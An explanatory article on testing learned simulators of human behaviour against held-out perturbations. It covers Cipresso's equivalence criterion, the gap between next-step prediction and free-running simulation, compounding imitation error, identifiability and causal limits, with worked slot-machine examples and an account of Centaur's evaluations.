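# Testing learned simulators of human behaviour on perturbations they were not fitted to

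## What is a held-out perturbation test?

A learned simulator of human behaviour is a computer model that generates what people might do over time, such as a player's choices in a game, a voter's answers to a questionnaire, or a customer's messages to a help desk. Researchers either fit the model to records of real people or instruct a language model to respond as a person would. Psychologists use simulators to test theories of learning and decision-making. Social scientists run surveys and experiments on them to save the cost of human participants. AI developers, who call them user simulators, use them to play the human side of a conversation when evaluating an AI agent.

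In most of these uses, someone wants to know how people would respond to a change, such as a new price, a reworded message or an unfamiliar AI agent. A close fit to past behaviour doesn't show whether a simulator can predict that response, so a held-out perturbation test checks it directly. Researchers choose a change, or perturbation, and exclude all human responses to it from the data used to build the simulator. They then expose both people and the simulator to the change and measure how much their behaviour differs.

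### Kinds of simulator

The oldest kind is the cognitive model, a handful of equations that a psychologist writes down to express a theory of how people decide. For repeated choices, a common version keeps a running value V for each option and updates the value of the chosen option after each payoff r:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single payoff moves the value. A second formula turns the values into choice probabilities, so that the option with the higher value is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. To fit the model to a person, the researcher looks for the learning rate and the amount of randomness that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

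A neural network trained on behavioural records does the same job with fewer assumptions. It receives the same inputs (the last action and its reward) and produces the same output, but it learns the update rule from the data. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, compared such networks with more than 30 cognitive models on the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. Networks with as few as two to four internal units predicted the animals' choices better than any of the cognitive models. However, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform those models, and people in comparable tasks complete perhaps 150 to 200. For the human data, Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on all participants, then trained small individual networks to imitate it.

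Researchers use language models to simulate people in two ways. The first is prompting, which needs no further training. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers give the model background characteristics such as age and education, describe an experimental condition, and ask how this type of person would respond. If the prompt instead contains one real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts, researchers call the result a digital twin. The second is fine-tuning, which means continuing a language model's training on human data. The best-known example is Centaur (2025), which started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Its training set, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. *Small Foundation Models of Human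 Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists successors that draw on social surveys and social media.

Simulators are becoming harder to classify as either cognitive models or language models. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026), published in October, presents CORE, a model that combines established psychological principles of memory and learning in one trainable network. CORE reads transcripts of experiments as a language model would, and Binz and Schulz fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments. A perturbation test can treat all of these systems alike because it compares only their behaviour.

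### Two slot machines

Suppose a person plays 100 rounds on two slot machines, A and B, which psychologists call bandits. Machine A pays out on 80% of plays and machine B on 20%. At round 50 the payoffs swap, and nobody tells the player. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, a simulation study that uses the same 80/20 payoffs, describes this task as a common way to assess cognitive flexibility across species.

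The perturbation is the swap at trial 50, and the trajectory is the record of one player's choices from the first trial to the last. Two players on the same machines will produce different trajectories, and so will one player on different days. A given payoff schedule therefore produces a probability distribution over trajectories.

Under the learning rule above, the swap can reveal differences in learning rate. By trial 50, a player who has mostly chosen A values it at about 0.8, but its true payoff rate has just dropped to 0.2. Each further play of A closes, on average, a fraction α of that gap, where α is the learning rate. The value takes about three plays to fall to 0.5 if α is 0.2, and 13 or 14 if α is 0.05. *How uncertain are you?* reports two experiments in which the share of choices going to people's preferred option dropped at the reversal and rose again one trial later. Simulated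 players following this type of learning rule reproduced the pattern, but a simulated player with no mechanism for handling reversals did not do so consistently.

Suppose the researchers fit their model only on sessions in which A pays 80% throughout. The sessions with a swap are then held out, as long as nobody used the human choices in them to set the model's parameters, pick the best of several candidate models or adjust the wording of a prompt. This condition is hard to verify for language models, because the published results of a famous experiment may be in the training text. Hullman and colleagues list such memorisation as one of the main threats to treating simulated participants as interchangeable with people.

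Holding out people is an easier test than holding out perturbations. Many published scores come from models trained on some players of a task and tested on other players of the same task. Oh and Gobet tested fourteen language models of up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Psych-101, on both new people and new experiments. For new participants in familiar experiments, all fourteen predicted choices better than the best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B (2025). In eighteen experiments outside the training set, only three did. Both tests used next-step prediction, in which the model is given a person's real history and predicts the next action. Comparing whole trajectories requires free-running simulation, in which the model continues from its own earlier choices.

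The last element is the test domain, the declared range within which the result is supposed to hold. For the slot machines, it might cover adults recruited online, sessions of 100 trials, a single swap between trials 30 and 70, and a record of which machine the player chose. Passing the test in this domain does not show how well the simulator predicts children's behaviour, response times, or choices between machines that swap every ten trials.

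### The criterion

The psychologist Pietro Cipresso put the test into a formula in March 2026. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, writes u for a perturbation and y for a trajectory. P_B(y | u) is the distribution of trajectories that the human system B produces under u, and P_M(y | u) is the distribution that the model M produces under the same u. A discrepancy D measures the distance between them; it is zero when they coincide. The model counts as functionally equivalent to the human system if

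$$\sup_{u \,\in\, \Pi^{\text{test}}} D\big(P_B(\cdot \mid u),\, P_M(\cdot \mid u)\big) \;\le\; \delta$$

where Π^test is the set of held-out perturbations and δ is the tolerance, the largest discrepancy that still counts as equivalent. The symbol "sup" stands for the largest value over the set, so the worst case decides. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and a simulator scores 0.03, 0.04 and 0.15 on three held-out swaps. Its average of about 0.07 would pass, but the criterion fails it on the third swap. That strictness suits a simulator whose users will not know in advance which kind of change they are going to ask about.

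Cipresso proposes the framework and illustrates it with a toy simulation of an artificial system with known equations. The paper contains no human data, so it gives no evidence that any simulator of people meets the standard. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) likewise defines a simulator's fidelity as the closeness of its distribution of behaviours to the real one, and labels each trajectory by person and session.

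A researcher can learn P_M almost exactly by running the model as often as the budget allows, but can estimate the human distribution only from a limited sample of players, so any verdict on the model is statistical. If players could choose between the stable machines and the machines that swap, cautious people might avoid the swap, and the two groups would differ before the first trial. Random assignment, for example by coin toss, prevents this self-selection. The groups then differ only by chance in everything except the machines they face, so the researcher can attribute a later gap between them to the swap, within sampling error.

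The average gap is the treatment effect:

$$\tau = E[\,Y \mid \text{swap}\,] - E[\,Y \mid \text{no swap}\,]$$

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of plays on machine A from trial 50 onwards. If that share averages 78% on the stable machines and 35% on those that swap, the treatment effect is minus 43 percentage points. The effect has to be an average over groups because nobody can observe the same player in the same session both with and without the swap. A simulator can run both conditions, which gives a simulated treatment effect to compare with the human one. The treatment effect is a narrower target than the criterion because it reduces two distributions of trajectories to one number.

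Two teams could apply Cipresso's formula to the same simulator and reach opposite conclusions, because the formula doesn't specify the perturbations, the outcomes, the discrepancy D or the size of δ. A test set of swaps at trials 49, 50 and 51 is barely harder than any one of those swaps alone, and Cipresso warns that structurally wrong models can look equivalent when the test covers only a narrow region. If people slow down after the swap, a team that records only their choices will miss it. D might compare the share of players on machine A at each trial or entire sequences of choices, and only the second can detect that real players go back and forth while simulated ones switch once. The size of δ depends on what the simulator is for. A team that wants to screen out bad questionnaire designs can accept a larger error than one that plans to skip the human study.

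### One person or a population

In Cipresso's main formulation, B is a single individual, and the model has to reproduce the distribution of trajectories that this person would generate. His definition of the domain therefore lists the admissible perturbations, the outputs, the time span and the rules for applying perturbations, but does not mention a population. Estimating the distribution takes many trajectories, and each session gives only one. A player who was surprised by an unannounced swap in the first session may expect it in the second. Cipresso acknowledges that the single-person version requires assumptions about the person's stability across trials, and these look doubtful when the perturbation is meant to be a surprise.

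Most studies therefore compare populations. The human side then becomes a mixture,

$$P(y \mid u) = \int P_B(y \mid u)\, dP(B),$$

which is the average of the individual distributions, weighted by how common each kind of person is. A model can match the mixture perfectly and be wrong about everyone in it. Take 100 players, of whom 50 learn fast (α = 0.2) and 50 slowly (α = 0.05), and build a digital twin of each. If every fast player gets a slow twin and every slow player a fast one, the simulated population is identical to the real one and the discrepancy is zero, yet not one twin resembles its original. For a casino that wants to forecast total play on machine A, this does no harm. For anyone who wants to know which players will keep losing money on it, the simulator is worse than useless.

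Averages obscure even more than mixtures do. If each player abruptly stops choosing A, but on a different trial, the share of players choosing A declines smoothly. A model in which every player shifts away from A gradually can fit that curve exactly, even though none of its simulated players behaves like a real one.

Psychologists call a process nonergodic if patterns across people differ from patterns within a person over time. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives speed and accuracy as the textbook case. Faster people are often more accurate than slower people, but when one person tries to go faster, their accuracy falls. A simulator fitted to differences between people could therefore predict that hurrying people makes them more accurate, when it makes them less accurate. The differences between group and individual patterns can be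 large. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* compared correlations within and between people and found up to four times as much variance in individuals as in groups.

Digital twins built on language models have shown the same weakness in tests so far. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), rich personal data seem to have added almost nothing to accuracy beyond demographics. Twins built from rich personal data had an average individual-level accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only a person's demographics, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629.

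In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral the social-media posts of real users and had each model fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes, for whom they often gave answers close to central values. Since most people are near the middle, a model that always answers like an average person has a fairly low average error. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and stronger models may do better. Neither study applied a perturbation, so both address the easier problem of matching people as they already are.

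### Where the idea comes from

Cipresso takes the logic of the test from system identification, a branch of engineering. An engineer who cannot open up a machine feeds it chosen inputs, records the outputs, and estimates a model that maps inputs to outputs. The engineer trusts the model if it predicts the machine's response to inputs that were not used to estimate it.

Social scientists faced the question of equivalence earlier, when they tried to compare simulations with each other. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) took a model of cultural change, in which neighbouring villages on a grid copy each other's customs, and modified Sugarscape, a much larger artificial society, to run the same process. They counted the distinct cultural regions that survived in each model. In eleven of twelve comparisons, they could not distinguish the two models statistically.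 In the twelfth, on a grid of 20 by 20 villages, one model averaged 16.25 regions and the other 9.23. They traced the gap to the order in which villages took their turns, a detail they had considered unimportant, and the gap disappeared when they changed that order. An average over the twelve conditions might well have hidden the gap, which is a practical argument for judging equivalence by the worst case.

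Axtell and colleagues drew three grades of equivalence from this exercise. Numerical identity means that two models give exactly the same numbers. Nobody expects this where chance plays a part, so nobody should expect it of people. Distributional equivalence means that the two models produce distributions of results that statistical tests cannot distinguish. Cipresso's criterion is of this kind, with a tolerance added. Relational equivalence, the weakest grade, requires only the same relationships among the results. For instance, a simulator of the slot-machine players would meet it if both simulated and real players abandoned machine A sooner when the payoffs were further apart.

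Much of the evidence modellers offer for their simulators is of the relational grade. Binz and Schulz ran CORE through 47 experiments and found that it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, or 75%. An effect generally counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the direction the original study reported, so an effect twice the human size would have scored as well as an exact match. The experiments came from the collection that supplied CORE's training data, so the 75% measures how well the model reproduces effects from familiar experiments.

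## Why can a model that fits past behaviour fail on a new perturbation?

A model that fits past behaviour can fail on a new perturbation for three reasons. Its good score may depend on the person's real history, which researchers supply to the model at every step. Small errors may build up once the model has to continue from its own output. The data may also contain too little variation to show how people respond to a change, in which case a better fit to the same data doesn't help.

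### Predicting one step at a time

Suppose someone plays the slot-machine game in which the payoffs swap at trial 50. They choose A, the better machine at first, up to trial 53, then realise that it has stopped paying and choose B from trial 54 to trial 100. Their 100 choices contain 99 transitions from one trial to the next, of which 98 are repeats and one is a switch.

Now take a model with a single rule, which is to repeat the previous choice with probability 0.98 and otherwise switch. It ignores payoffs altogether. The usual score for next-step prediction is the mean negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the player's actual next choice. Lower is better. For this player the score comes to

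$$-\frac{98 \ln 0.98 + \ln 0.02}{99} \approx 0.06,$$

against 0.69 for guessing. If the more probable option counts as the prediction, the model gets 98 of the 99 transitions right.

The model predicts well after the swap mostly because the player detected the swap and the model copied the player's new choice one trial later. At trial 54 the model predicts A and is wrong. Before trial 55 the researchers input the player's latest choice, B, so the model predicts B, and its predictions stay correct until the end.

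Free-running simulation removes this help. The model treats A and B alike, so when it starts on a random machine, it picks each half the time, both before and after the swap. From trial 50 onwards, the real player chose B, the newly better machine, on 47 of 51 trials, while the simulated players choose it 50% of the time on average. They switch about twice per session, at moments unrelated to the payoffs, and the simulated treatment effect of the swap is exactly zero. If every run started on A instead, the share of runs on A would decline smoothly to 57% at trial 50 and 51% at trial 100, still with no drop at the swap.

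Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (August 2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a repetition model of this kind as a baseline for testing Centaur, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They also tested a smaller Centaur built on Llama-3.1-8B, both Llama models without the fine-tuning, and cognitive models designed for each task. They ran every model on three tasks, each in both next-step prediction and free-running simulation. In the free-running simulations, they sampled each choice from the model's probabilities.

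The first task was the 80/20 game with a swap at trial 50. Centaur's training data included a related game with several reversals. Centaur beat Llama-3.1-70B at next-step prediction, but when run freely it showed only a weak reversal, and the plain Llama model came closer to the expected pattern. In some runs Centaur settled on machine A after the first few trials and kept choosing it after the swap. In others its share of A choices stayed between 40% and 60%, roughly as it would under random choice.

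However, Namazova and colleagues simulated the reversal data with a value-learning rule of the kind introduced earlier, using a learning rate of 0.5 and 32 random seeds. This part of the study therefore compares Centaur with an artificial learner rather than with people. In the free runs, Centaur received no information about which learner it was supposed to match, so a modest difference in the speed of reversal would mean little. The runs in which Centaur never reversed are harder to dismiss, because people usually switch within several trials of such a swap.

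The artificial learner also shows how a score can favour the wrong model. With the randomness that Namazova and colleagues gave it, it never assigns more than about 92% probability to any choice, so its mean negative log-likelihood can't fall below 0.079. It would score worse than the repetition model on the 100-trial player above, even though it adapts to the swap and the repetition model doesn't. Someone who saw only the two scores would have no reason to refit the learner's randomness to that player, which might reverse the ranking.

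The second task, the horizon task, used human data. The experimenter dictates the first four plays on two machines, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. People with six choices left pass over the better-looking machine more often, because they can still use what they learn about the other one. Namazova and colleagues fitted a value-learning model to 25 participants and tested on the remaining six, a small test set. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the value-learning model did. In free runs, however, Centaur failed to reproduce the effect of the number of remaining choices, or the increase in good choices that people show over the six free plays as they move from exploring to exploiting.

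The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur's fine-tuning did not include. Participants sort cards by colour, form or number, work out the current rule from feedback, and have to notice when it changes. The human data came from 375 undergraduates, a fifth of whom formed the test set. A four-parameter model designed for this task beat Centaur in both next-step prediction and free runs. Centaur kept using old rules after negative feedback, and switched away from correct ones after positive feedback, substantially more often than people did. Because Centaur was already behind in next-step prediction, the evidence for a gap between the two kinds of test comes from the first two tasks, not this one.

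Centaur did better on the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, partly by chance, to one of two further choices. Its developers reported that its free runs matched the human distribution. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested language models that had not been trained on this task and received only retrieved information about its structure. These models fitted the human data about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference, so Centaur's match may not come from fine-tuning on human choices. None of these results shows how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

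### Errors that accumulate

The repetition model fails because it does not respond to payoffs. A model that responds almost correctly can also go wrong in a free run, because each mistake changes the situation in which it makes its next choice. After a few mistakes, the history may be unlike any in the model's data.

Machine-learning researchers know this problem from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations, such as a human driver's steering. For a behavioural simulator, the "expert" is simply the person. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the imitator picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T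 steps, the expected total cost J then satisfies

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the extra cost could not exceed εT.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the loss grows with the square of the session length. An imitator that errs with probability ε at each step makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it cannot recover, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from that point on. With one mistake per thousand steps, it loses on average 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the session almost quadruples the loss. In next-step prediction, the same imitator would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

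An imitator can do badly even if its errors don't throw it off permanently. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example with a formula for the expected number of mistakes. By that formula, a model that errs on 2% of steps when given the correct previous output makes about 38 mistakes in 100 steps when given its own previous output instead.

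These are worst cases. The quadratic cost does occur on some problems, but many are milder. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert, placed in the imitator's position, could get back on course within a few steps. This bound requires a low error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches. To achieve that, they proposed DAgger, an algorithm that runs the imitator, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. For a simulator of people, this would mean showing participants a simulated history and asking for their next move. That is feasible for a card game, but hard to imagine for three months of somebody's spending.

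How far a mistake carries also depends on the simulator. In the value-learning rule, the influence of any one payoff fades as new payoffs arrive. A language model that generates choices from a transcript has all its earlier choices in front of it, and in human data a long run of A is usually followed by another A. This may explain the Centaur runs that never left machine A, though Namazova and colleagues did not test the cause. (User drift, in which an intervention in the prompt changes what kind of person the model simulates, is a different problem and can occur on the very first step.)

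Later work changed the picture considerably. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied models trained to maximise the likelihood of each next action, which is also how developers train language models. Suppose there are K candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and the training data consist of n independent trajectories. With probability at least 1 − η, the selected model satisfies

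$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2 \ln (K/\eta)}{n},$$

where D_H, the Hellinger distance, measures how far apart the real and simulated distributions of whole trajectories are. With a million candidates, 1,000 trajectories and η at 5%, the bound is 0.034, whether a session lasts ten trials or a thousand. Next-step training can therefore be enough for accurate free runs, even when the person being imitated behaves partly at random.

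Session length, T, still matters in two situations. If the model uses separate parameters for each step, the number of candidates grows with T and the bound loosens. If the expert acts partly at random and penalties arise at every step, Foster and colleagues showed that the number of trajectories needed to keep the total penalty low can grow with T².

Simulators of people rarely satisfy the assumption that one candidate model is exactly right. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without this assumption, even if the class contains a good approximation, next-step training can select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the truth is larger than that approximation's by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. They proved that every training objective that sums losses over steps has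 this limitation. In one of their examples, the models use only the current state, but the expert's actions depend on the full history. A repetition model of a player who keeps track of payoffs has the same defect.

The guarantee also assumes that free runs take place under the conditions that produced the training data, and a held-out perturbation changes those conditions by design. A model trained only on sessions in which A's reward rate stays at 80% may satisfy the bound in those sessions, but the bound does not apply to sessions with a swap.

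Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, such as steering or hand movements, than when they are choices between a few options. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. More complicated imitators, such as those that plan several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, as can plain next-step training if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends more exploratory data.

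### Inputs that never vary

Too little spread in the data causes trouble even for a model that makes no errors at all under familiar conditions. Suppose a fitness app sends every user exactly one reminder a day, and the company wants to know what three would do. Let x(t) be a user's exercise on day t, in units of ten minutes, and u the number of reminders. Suppose exercise follows

$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + b\,u + c + \text{noise},$$

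where the noise averages zero. Half of each day's level carries over to the next, b is the effect of one reminder, and c is what the user adds without any.

When users get one reminder a day (u = 1), the data depend on b and c only through their sum. If that sum is 1, exercise settles at a mean of 2, or twenty minutes a day. One model might attribute all of it to the reminders (b = 1, c = 0) and another none of it (b = 0, c = 1). Both generate exactly the same distribution of trajectories, so they score the same on next-step prediction and free-running simulation. No amount of extra data collected at one reminder a day would distinguish them. At three reminders a day, however, the first model settles at a mean of 6 and the second at 2.

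Any b fits equally well if c = 1 − b, and the predicted mean at three reminders is then 2 + 4b. If reminders annoy people slightly, with b at −0.25, exercise falls to ten minutes. The same problem arises with a neural network, even though it has no parameters called b and c. The app's records don't determine what happens at three reminders, so the network's prediction would come from its architecture or from other data. A language model might make a sensible guess from what people have written about reminders, but a good fit to the app's records would not be evidence for that guess.

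The remedy is to vary the input. If the app sends no reminders for some weeks, exercise settles at 2c, so c and then b can be calculated. But two levels of u only determine a straight line, and the real response may be a curve. Replacing u with u² in the equation changes nothing at zero or one reminder, but with b = 1 and c = 0 it raises the predicted mean at three reminders from 6 to 18. Inputs must also vary separately for their effects to be distinguished. If every extra reminder comes with a discount, it can't be determined from the records which of them changed the amount of exercise.

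Cipresso calls a set of perturbations informative if any two different models in the class produce distinguishable trajectories under at least one of them. He measures this with

$$\Delta(\Pi) = \inf_{\theta_1 \neq \theta_2}\; \sup_{u \in \Pi}\; D\big(P_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid u),\, P_{\theta_2}(\cdot \mid u)\big),$$

where θ stands for a model's parameters and "inf" for the smallest value over all pairs. The formula finds the two models that are hardest to tell apart and takes the perturbation that separates them best. For the app with u fixed at 1, Δ is zero. As a measure it has a flaw, because b = 1 and b = 1.0001 produce nearly identical trajectories under any ordinary perturbation. For models with continuously adjustable parameters, Δ is therefore normally zero however much the inputs vary. Cipresso also states a condition without this flaw, called structural identifiability. It requires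 only that two different parameter values never produce exactly the same trajectories under every admissible perturbation.

Cipresso tested the effect of poor inputs in a simulation. He generated data from a linear system, once with richly varied inputs and once with nearly constant ones. He fitted a model to each dataset by standard methods and compared both models with the true system on new inputs. He measured the discrepancy with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the simulated trajectories, on average, to turn their distribution into the real one. The distance was 0.35 for the model fitted to varied inputs and 1.62 for the model fitted to nearly constant ones. The second model did worse, as the reminder example predicts, but the size of the gap is specific to this system and its test inputs, and Cipresso doesn't report the coefficients.

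### What observation leaves open

Even when an input varies in the records, a model can get its effect wrong if people chose the input themselves. Suppose an exercise app lets users turn reminders on or off. In the records, half the users have reminders on and exercise, and the other half have them off and don't. The reminders might cause the exercise, or keen people might both exercise and turn reminders on, with the reminders having no effect. Both explanations fit the records perfectly. If the company switches reminders on for everyone, all users will exercise under the first explanation, but only half will under the second.

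*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Its causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of other variables and unobserved background factors. An intervention replaces one of these functions, for example by setting reminders to "on" for everybody. The hierarchy has three layers of questions: what occurs together when nobody intervenes (observational), what would happen under an intervention (interventional), and what would have happened to a particular case if something had been different (counterfactual).

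In *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the interventional layer of a true model "collapses" to the observational one if every causal model that matches all of its observational probabilities also matches all of its interventional ones. The paper states a theorem that the set of true models for which this happens has measure zero, under a suitable encoding of causal models as points in a space. If a true model were drawn at random from that space, with no region given special weight, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

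The theorem implies that observational data almost never determine the effects of all interventions, but they may still determine some. It also applies only when no further assumptions are made. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that in its setting the interventional layer never collapses without assumptions, and notes that researchers usually get around this by ruling out some causal models in advance. An analyst who knows that nothing influences both reminders and exercise, and that exercise doesn't influence reminders, can work out the effect of reminders on exercise directly from the records, though the resulting prediction is only as reliable as that knowledge.

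Observational data can lack much of the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional ones takes a number of bits that grows with n². Even infinite observational data would not close this gap. The paper gives this as one reason why language models trained to predict observational data need not become competent about interventions, although the result covers specially constructed worst cases.

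Real training data are seldom purely observational. Internet text includes reports of experiments, and Psych-101, Centaur's training set, consists of records from experiments in which researchers controlled the conditions. Such data provide direct evidence about interventions, but only those that somebody carried out.

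## How new must a test perturbation be?

A test perturbation should be at least as unlike the training data as the changes the simulator's users will ask about. If a casino wants to forecast how next month's customers will play its current slot machines, it needs to test the simulator on new players. To forecast play on a machine that hasn't been built yet, it needs a test on machines that aren't in the training data.

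### From new people to new domains

For a simulator fitted to the slot-machine game in which the payoffs swap at trial 50, the least novel test uses new players of the same game. Passing this test shows that the simulator has not merely memorised individuals, but it doesn't show how well the simulator handles an unfamiliar change, because the training data already contain other people's reactions to this swap.

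New conditions in a known study are a slightly harder test. For example, the training data might have swaps at trials 30 and 50, and the held-out condition might have a swap at trial 40. A simulator can often pass by copying the nearest condition in its training data. Suppose a survey experiment shows people different versions of a news article and asks for an answer from 1 to 7. The held-out version leads 30% of readers to answer one point higher than they would after any other version. A simulator that repeats the answers from the other versions is off by 0.3 points on average, or 5% of the scale's range. This error looks very small, even though the simulator predicts that the held-out version has no effect. These tests therefore need a baseline that predicts no change.

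A new cover story keeps the rules and payoffs but changes the words, for instance from slot machines to fishing ponds. This tests whether the simulator treats the two descriptions as the same problem. But if people choose between ponds exactly as they choose between machines, a simulator that ignores the story will pass. Changing the structure of the task is more demanding because rules that worked in the original task may no longer apply. For example, if a third machine is added, a simulator that has learned to switch to "the other machine" after a few losses has no rule for choosing between the other two.

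A new study changes the instructions, the questions and often the kind of participant at once. This is close to how social scientists would use a simulator, but a failure doesn't show which change caused it. A new domain, such as logic puzzles for a simulator trained on gambling, involves a kind of problem that was in none of the training experiments. A pass suggests that the simulator has learned something general about people, either during fine-tuning or in the language model's earlier training. Testing the language model without fine-tuning helps to separate these explanations.

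The order is only rough, since a small change of rules can alter behaviour more than a new topic does, and researchers decide for themselves what counts as a domain. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a language model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. The researchers tested its predictions of individual behaviour in 29 domains and left four of them out of the training for that task. These four test Chiron on new questions more than on a new kind of behaviour, because all four are questionnaires, as are most of the training domains. Three of them also supplied data for another of Chiron's tasks, scoring people's psychological traits.

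### Centaur's held-out tests

Centaur's developers tested it at several of these levels. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from Llama 3.1 70B (2024) and left its parameters unchanged. They added small trainable matrices to its layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Where the original layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer uses

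$$W + BA,$$

where B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, that means 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Across the whole of Centaur, the additions amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. Training took one pass through Psych-101, or about five days on a single processor. Only the human responses in each transcript counted towards the loss, so Centaur learned to predict people's choices and not to complete the experimenters' instructions.

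For the test on new people, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the remaining 10%. For the other tests, they used experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaces the spaceships in the training data's two-step task with magic carpets. Another, Maggie's farm, extends a familiar two-armed bandit task to three options. A third uses logic questions modelled on the American law school admission test. The scores are mean negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

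| What is new | Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Held-out participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | Three-armed bandit | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in how many responses they allow and in how predictable people are.

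The three-armed bandit is less novel than it seems, because Psych-101 contains bandits with two options and bandits with more than three. The cognitive model is also a weak baseline. It scored only 0.98, when random guessing among three options would score ln 3, or about 1.10. Llama's 0.62 is a more useful comparison, and Centaur clearly improved on it.

Binz and colleagues deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101. They offered no cognitive model as a baseline because it was unclear how such a model could generalise from unrelated tasks. However, Llama's pretraining text almost certainly includes logic puzzles, so the domain was absent only from the fine-tuning data.

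All these differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat individual responses as the sample, and the 510,154 responses from Maggie's farm all come from one experiment. They show that Centaur predicts this experiment better than Llama does, but not how well it would predict experiments with other changes of structure. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this by testing six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur predicted people well in all six, while smaller models and models without fine-tuning did not do so consistently.

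*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) reported a broader test using Psych-201, a new dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants that includes Psych-101's experiments among hundreds of others. On tasks Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people better than the base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The improvement is therefore fairly certain, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48.

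Psych-201 also shows that a test on new participants can reveal little. Eight of the models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned on Psych-101 scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide. With enough trainable parameters in its adapter, a 0.6-billion-parameter model could match a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants.

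All of these scores come from next-step prediction. Even on tasks close to its training data, Centaur often went wrong in free-running simulation.

### Does Centaur use the instructions?

People's choices often repeat or alternate in regular ways, and a model can use these patterns to predict the next choice. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these patterns. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models when they removed the information about the task, but when they removed the choice history in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

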